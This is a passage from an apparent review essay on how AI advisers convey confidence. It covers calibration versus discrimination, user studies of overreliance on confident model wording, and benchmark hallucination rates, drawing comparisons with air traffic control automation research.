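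Zingale and Woroch cite an objection to this division of work from Dekker and Woods (2002), who argued that designers should stop assigning each task to whichever does it better, person or machine, because automation changes the work that remains. At Maastricht, controllers would handle only the demanding flights. They would get less practice with routine flights but might still have to take one over if a storm blocked its route. The software would then have to detect the problem early enough for the controller to understand the situation and act.

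## Confidence information from AI advisers

At Maastricht, the software would have to recognise which flights it cannot handle. People who use an AI adviser depend on software in a similar way. Here, an AI adviser is a language model, such as GPT or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary text. It may express its confidence as a percentage or in a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", and the user has to decide how much to trust it.

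### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, engineers can take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scale them to add up to 100%. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. If C has the highest probability, at 46%, the model answers C, but its explanation can sound as sure as if the probability were 99%.

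Open questions need another method because the same answer can be worded in several ways. A model might divide its probability between "Everest" and "Mount Everest", and neither figure would show how likely the answer is to be right. For trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues therefore gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

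Engineers can also ask a model the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If eight replies out of ten mean the same thing, the confidence estimate is 80%. This works without access to the token probabilities, but ten replies take ten times the computing of one, and a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it every time.

The simplest way to get an AI adviser's confidence is to ask for a percentage. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 in a separate request after each answer. The model generates this number as text, just as it generates its answer. As the title indicates, the number followed the model's commitment to its answer more closely than whether the answer was right.

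Confidence expressed in words is even vaguer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models chose from ten phrases with fixed meanings, including "Better than even" for 50–60%, "Likely" for 60–70% and "Almost certain" for 90–100%, but a user who sees only the word "likely" can't tell that it means 60–70%.

These methods can give very different figures for the same answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small models on hard ten-option questions, and they answered 16% to 29% correctly. The models' stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. The worst cases were answers with low, spread-out token probabilities but high stated confidence. Today's leading models are far more capable, so their gaps may differ in size, but a designer who wants to show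 "the model's confidence" still has to choose which figure to use.

### When 90% means 70%

An aid's confidence estimates are well calibrated if they match how often its answers are correct, so that nine in ten answers marked 90% are correct. This differs from trust calibration, which compares a user's trust with an aid's reliability. A user can completely trust confidence estimates that are badly calibrated.

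Suppose an AI adviser reports 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, but only 70 are right. The user expects 10 errors and gets 30. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone will follow this advice expecting to gain 10 percentage points in accuracy, but will lose 10 instead.

The label also leads users to skip worthwhile checks. In the earlier high-workload example, checking was worthwhile if the chance of error exceeded 25%. Here the real chance is 30%, but the label implies 10%, so the user doesn't check. Using the figures from that example, the user loses an average of 180 seconds without checking and 162 seconds with checking, including the time the check takes.

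A common summary measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |confidence − accuracy|,

where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. If the same adviser marks another 100 answers 60% and gets 55 of them right, the two gaps are 20 and 5 points, and the calibration error is 12.5 points.

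### Separating right answers from wrong ones

An adviser's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. An adviser that is right 70% of the time and rates its confidence in every answer at 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers get the same rating. Another adviser might give all its right answers 99% and all its wrong ones 95%. It is very poorly calibrated, yet a user who noticed the pattern could catch every error.

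Discrimination is how well an adviser's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure it with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUC is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when it separates right and wrong answers perfectly. The adviser with 200 answers has an AUC of only 0.58.

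Engineers who have checked those 200 answers could relabel 90% as 70% and 60% as 55%. That would remove the calibration error but leave the AUC at 0.58, because the answers would still be ranked in the same order of confidence. Bad calibration is therefore fairly easy to fix with enough checked answers, while fixing poor discrimination requires a better source of confidence.

A correction to an AI adviser's stated confidence holds only for the kind of question engineers tested it on. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting confident wording as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the specific task and setting.

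### An estimate in place of a fixed figure

An AI adviser's confidence is an estimate that may itself be wrong, and the user usually has no training in what it means. This is the main difference from the air traffic experiments and related studies, in which the experimenters decided how reliable the aid would be in each situation. In Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle task, for example, the labels were accurate by design and the students had learned what they meant.

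The earlier experiments therefore show how people use accurate labels. They provide little evidence about what happens when a label is too high, or is accurate for one subject and not for another. A careful user would discount a label of unknown accuracy. If "90%" is equally likely to mean 90% or 70%, the best estimate is 80%. But this adjustment requires some idea of how far off the label might be, which few users have.

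An AI adviser's answer and its stated confidence can both be wrong when the model lacks some piece of information, because its input may not indicate that anything is missing. The same can happen with a conflict probe that has an outdated flight plan.

### What users think a model knows

Users of a chat service normally see the model's text but not its probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much users lose by not seeing them. They gave 301 people 40 questions each, along with a model's answers. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or short trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

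In the first experiment, 122 participants read the model's answer and its normal explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

| Model | Discrimination (AUC) of the model's token probabilities | Discrimination (AUC) of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the participants, who had only the explanations, did little better than chance. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

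The researchers varied the explanations shown to the other 179 participants, starting some with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure". Participants' estimates rose with each step in stated confidence, so they did take in the wording. But their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, which was no guide to accuracy. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, compared with about nine for a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence. Across the three models, discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, so the extra words made participants more confident in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

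In this experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low token probability. Calibration and discrimination both improved. This is a simulation, since no participant used an adviser whose wording reliably matched its probabilities, but it suggests that fairly simple changes of wording could convey some of the information in the probabilities.

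Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, even in the matched cases. Overall, they were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, which was right 52% of the time, and 45% with PaLM 2, which was right 47% of the time. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As the calculations for an ideal user would predict, knowing that an answer is doubtful does not help a person who has no better one.

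Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why explanations sound more confident than the probabilities warrant. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most likely next text supports it. The finding that stated confidence tracks commitment fits the second guess but does not rule out the first.

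### One percentage, or one for each step

Participants in that study had no way to look things up. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) added links and a search panel. They recruited 192 Americans who had degrees but no medical job, and gave each of them eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong.

One group of 48 saw no confidence information. A second group saw a single confidence percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the answer's reasoning with a confidence percentage for each step. The last group saw shading on individual words, which was darker where the token probability was lower.

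| Display | Agreed with the adviser | Final answer right | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One percentage | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| A percentage for each step | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Shading on each word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy. The experiment was large enough to find medium-sized effects, but a small benefit or harm remains possible.

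The word-shading display made people agree more with the adviser, and the reported averages rose for both its right and its wrong answers. The displays with a single percentage or step-by-step percentages made people less sure of their own answers.

The step-by-step display also discouraged checking. Participants who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without confidence information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer without leaving the page. If so, they judged it no better than people who looked elsewhere. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain because the paper also gives rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, both too low to average 32%.

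The reason accuracy stayed flat is unclear because the researchers deliberately used typical confidence figures, which are often too high, and did not measure how good they were. Participants may have ignored useful figures, or the figures may not have been useful. The older designs have the advantage of using fixed labels, which let researchers distinguish between these explanations.

The displays differed in their graphics and the source of their figures, as well as in their level of detail. The word shading came from token probabilities, and the percentages came from asking the model. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences on the grounds that such displays work this way in practice. But the source of the figures or the look of the display could explain the extra agreement with shaded answers.

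### What "I think" is worth

Expressing confidence in words is also difficult because readers interpret the words differently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, paired English with French, German and Japanese and recruited 45 people for each pair. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

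| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded replies that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| The two multiplied | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row shows the researchers' estimate of how often a person would rely on a strongly worded reply that is wrong. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak. But the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, which reduced the protection the hedging gave. Japanese speakers often say "I think" to be polite, and readers apparently allowed for that.

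Rathi and colleagues call these rates overreliance, which is a little strong. Nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's strongly worded replies in English were right, so relying on them could be sensible if looking up the answer takes a long time. The error rates also come from exam questions, while the reliance rates come from geography questions, and people might have trusted the exam answers less.

A more serious problem is that the models' confident wording was a poor sign of accuracy. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, and two of Meta's Llama models were no more accurate when they did. These models are now old, and the researchers had to prompt them to express any confidence. Without such prompting, models seldom hedge, and people rely on plain replies even more than on strongly worded ones.

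### How often current models guess

An adviser can also signal low confidence by declining to answer. This signal has only two levels and needs no interpretation. The leading AI models differ widely in how they use it.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them hard factual questions on business, law, health, science and other subjects. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined. The benchmark's page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right, including partial answers and refusals. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*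 (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can use these figures to estimate how many of 100 questions a model gets right and how many it gets wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its full answers that are right |
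|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 87% |

Users need the last column because, when they receive an answer, they do not know whether the model should have declined. The hallucination rate covers only questions the model should have declined, so it does not directly measure how likely an answer is to be right. Treating it as if it did is the same mistake as reading a probe's hit rate as the chance that an alert is true. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5, but its answers are more often right because there are fewer questions it should have declined.

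How often a model guesses is also separate from how much it knows. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy, yet it guesses more than its predecessor did. Whether guessing helps the user depends on the stakes. Compared with Carbon, Fable 5.2 gives about 21 more right answers per 100 questions and 7 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good, assuming the user cannot check the answers.

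The benchmark shows that a user who switches from one leading model to another, or even changes a setting, may need to read a confident answer differently. Carbon's rate, for example, was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The benchmark leaves out questions that most models find easy, so all these models make fewer mistakes in everyday use. It also doesn't test whether a confidence percentage beside each answer would be well calibrated.

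### Describing weak areas as well as scoring answers

The rerouting experiment suggests that an AI adviser should come with a description of where it is weak, as well as any confidence score on each answer. The best argument for this is that a description based on test results can correct the scores. For example, if tests show that answers marked 90% are right only 70% of the time on questions about recent regulations, including that result in the description corrects the scores for those questions.

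Artificial Analysis already breaks down its results by subject, and its software results by programming language, so an organisation could tell its staff that a model is weaker in one language than another. Staff would need little effort to use this information, since they know which language they are working in.

However, weak areas are harder to recognise in open-ended use. A controller can see that an aircraft is climbing, but a person asking about a drug interaction cannot tell whether the model's training covered that drug well. The model may also be much less reliable on one of two questions that look alike to the user. A broad warning about "medical questions" would be true, but it would barely help someone who asks only medical questions, because it would not show which answers to doubt.

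Descriptions also go out of date, as they would if an air traffic tool were retrained. New models come out every few weeks, some with several effort settings, so testers would have to repeat their counts often.

There is also no good evidence yet that such descriptions improve decisions about AI advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using language models for health information. It measured trust and how confident people felt about when to use a model, but not whether they used it at the right times. Participants saw the message once and read scripted conversations, so it is also unclear whether any effect would last.

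The lesson seems most likely to hold for AI advisers that do a narrow task. A hospital that uses one model to summarise referral letters can count the model's errors on each kind of letter, and staff can see which kind they are reading. The lesson is much weaker for a general chat service, where a confidence score on each answer may be the only practical option, provided that someone has checked the scores.

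### A practical way to check

In the matched cases, Steyvers and colleagues' participants could recognise doubtful answers but did no better, because they had no other answer to give. In the simulated chemical plant, by contrast, people could open a picture that showed whether an alarm was correct, and the graded alarms indicated when this was worth doing. Confidence information seems to help only when people can check the advice in a similar way.

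Such checks exist for some AI advice. A programmer can run tests on suggested code, and a lawyer can look up a case that the model cites. Both take much less time than redoing the whole job, so a label that shows the user where to check could save effort.

Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment is the main reason for doubt. Their participants had links and a search engine, but those who saw no confidence display still accepted about half of the wrong answers. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. A layperson's search may not catch the error on a hard medical question.

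Weak checks can lower accuracy. According to the averages in the paper's text, the group without a display rejected about 48% of the adviser's wrong answers, but also 17% of its right ones. Because half of the adviser's answers were wrong, this raised accuracy from 50% to about 66%. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, they would have scored about 79%, or 11 points less than by accepting every answer. Rejecting answers at these rates helps only if the adviser is right less than about 74% of the time. People would probably reject fewer answers from a better adviser, but many current systems are well above 74% on ordinary questions, so a check has to be accurate as well as convenient.

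A tool for checking an AI's answers may also change people's attitudes more than their actions. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that links each claim in an AI's answer about scientific papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this display than with an ordinary one (*p* = 0.015), but their reliance on the model did not change significantly (*p* = 0.313). One suggested explanation is that their trust in the new display offset their doubts about the model. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in reliance.

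On balance, the principle carries over, but the particular check has to be shown to help. Before adding links or a search panel, designers could measure how many errors users catch with it and how many correct answers they reject. If users reject many correct answers, it may be better to send doubtful cases to someone with the knowledge to judge them.

### Measuring decisions as well as trust

This lesson has the most support. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, displays changed what people did without significantly changing their general ratings of the AI, while *PaperTrail* found the reverse. Finding either result required measuring both ratings and behaviour. In the air traffic research, too, trust and behaviour did not always change together. For example, participants trusted faulty resolution advice less but depended on it just as much.

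Many researchers still measure trust without measuring how people use the advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six experiments and surveys on AI advice in risky situations. Few measured what people did after the AI had made an error, and none formally compared people's reliance with the system's accuracy over time. In one study that did introduce errors, reliance fell less than trust. The review covers only six studies, and this last finding comes mainly from one of them, so the review is better evidence of what researchers leave out than of how people behave.

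Researchers can score a decision only if they know the right answer. This is possible for exam questions and conflicts between aircraft, but not for much of what people ask AI advisers, such as whether to change careers. Experimenters therefore choose factual questions. They also make the adviser wrong unusually often, so people may behave differently than they would with a tool that is nearly always right.

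Agreement is also an imperfect sign of reliance, because a user who gives the same answer as the adviser may have accepted its advice or reached that answer alone. Asking users for their own answer first would distinguish the two cases, but it would also make them think harder than they normally would.

Trust ratings still have some value. They are easy to collect, and they can help explain why people stop using a tool, which a count of accepted answers cannot do if those people never open it again. But a developer who has only ratings cannot tell whether a new confidence display has made users more careful with the tool's wrong answers or with its right ones. To find out, the developer needs a set of questions with known answers and a record of which advice people accepted.
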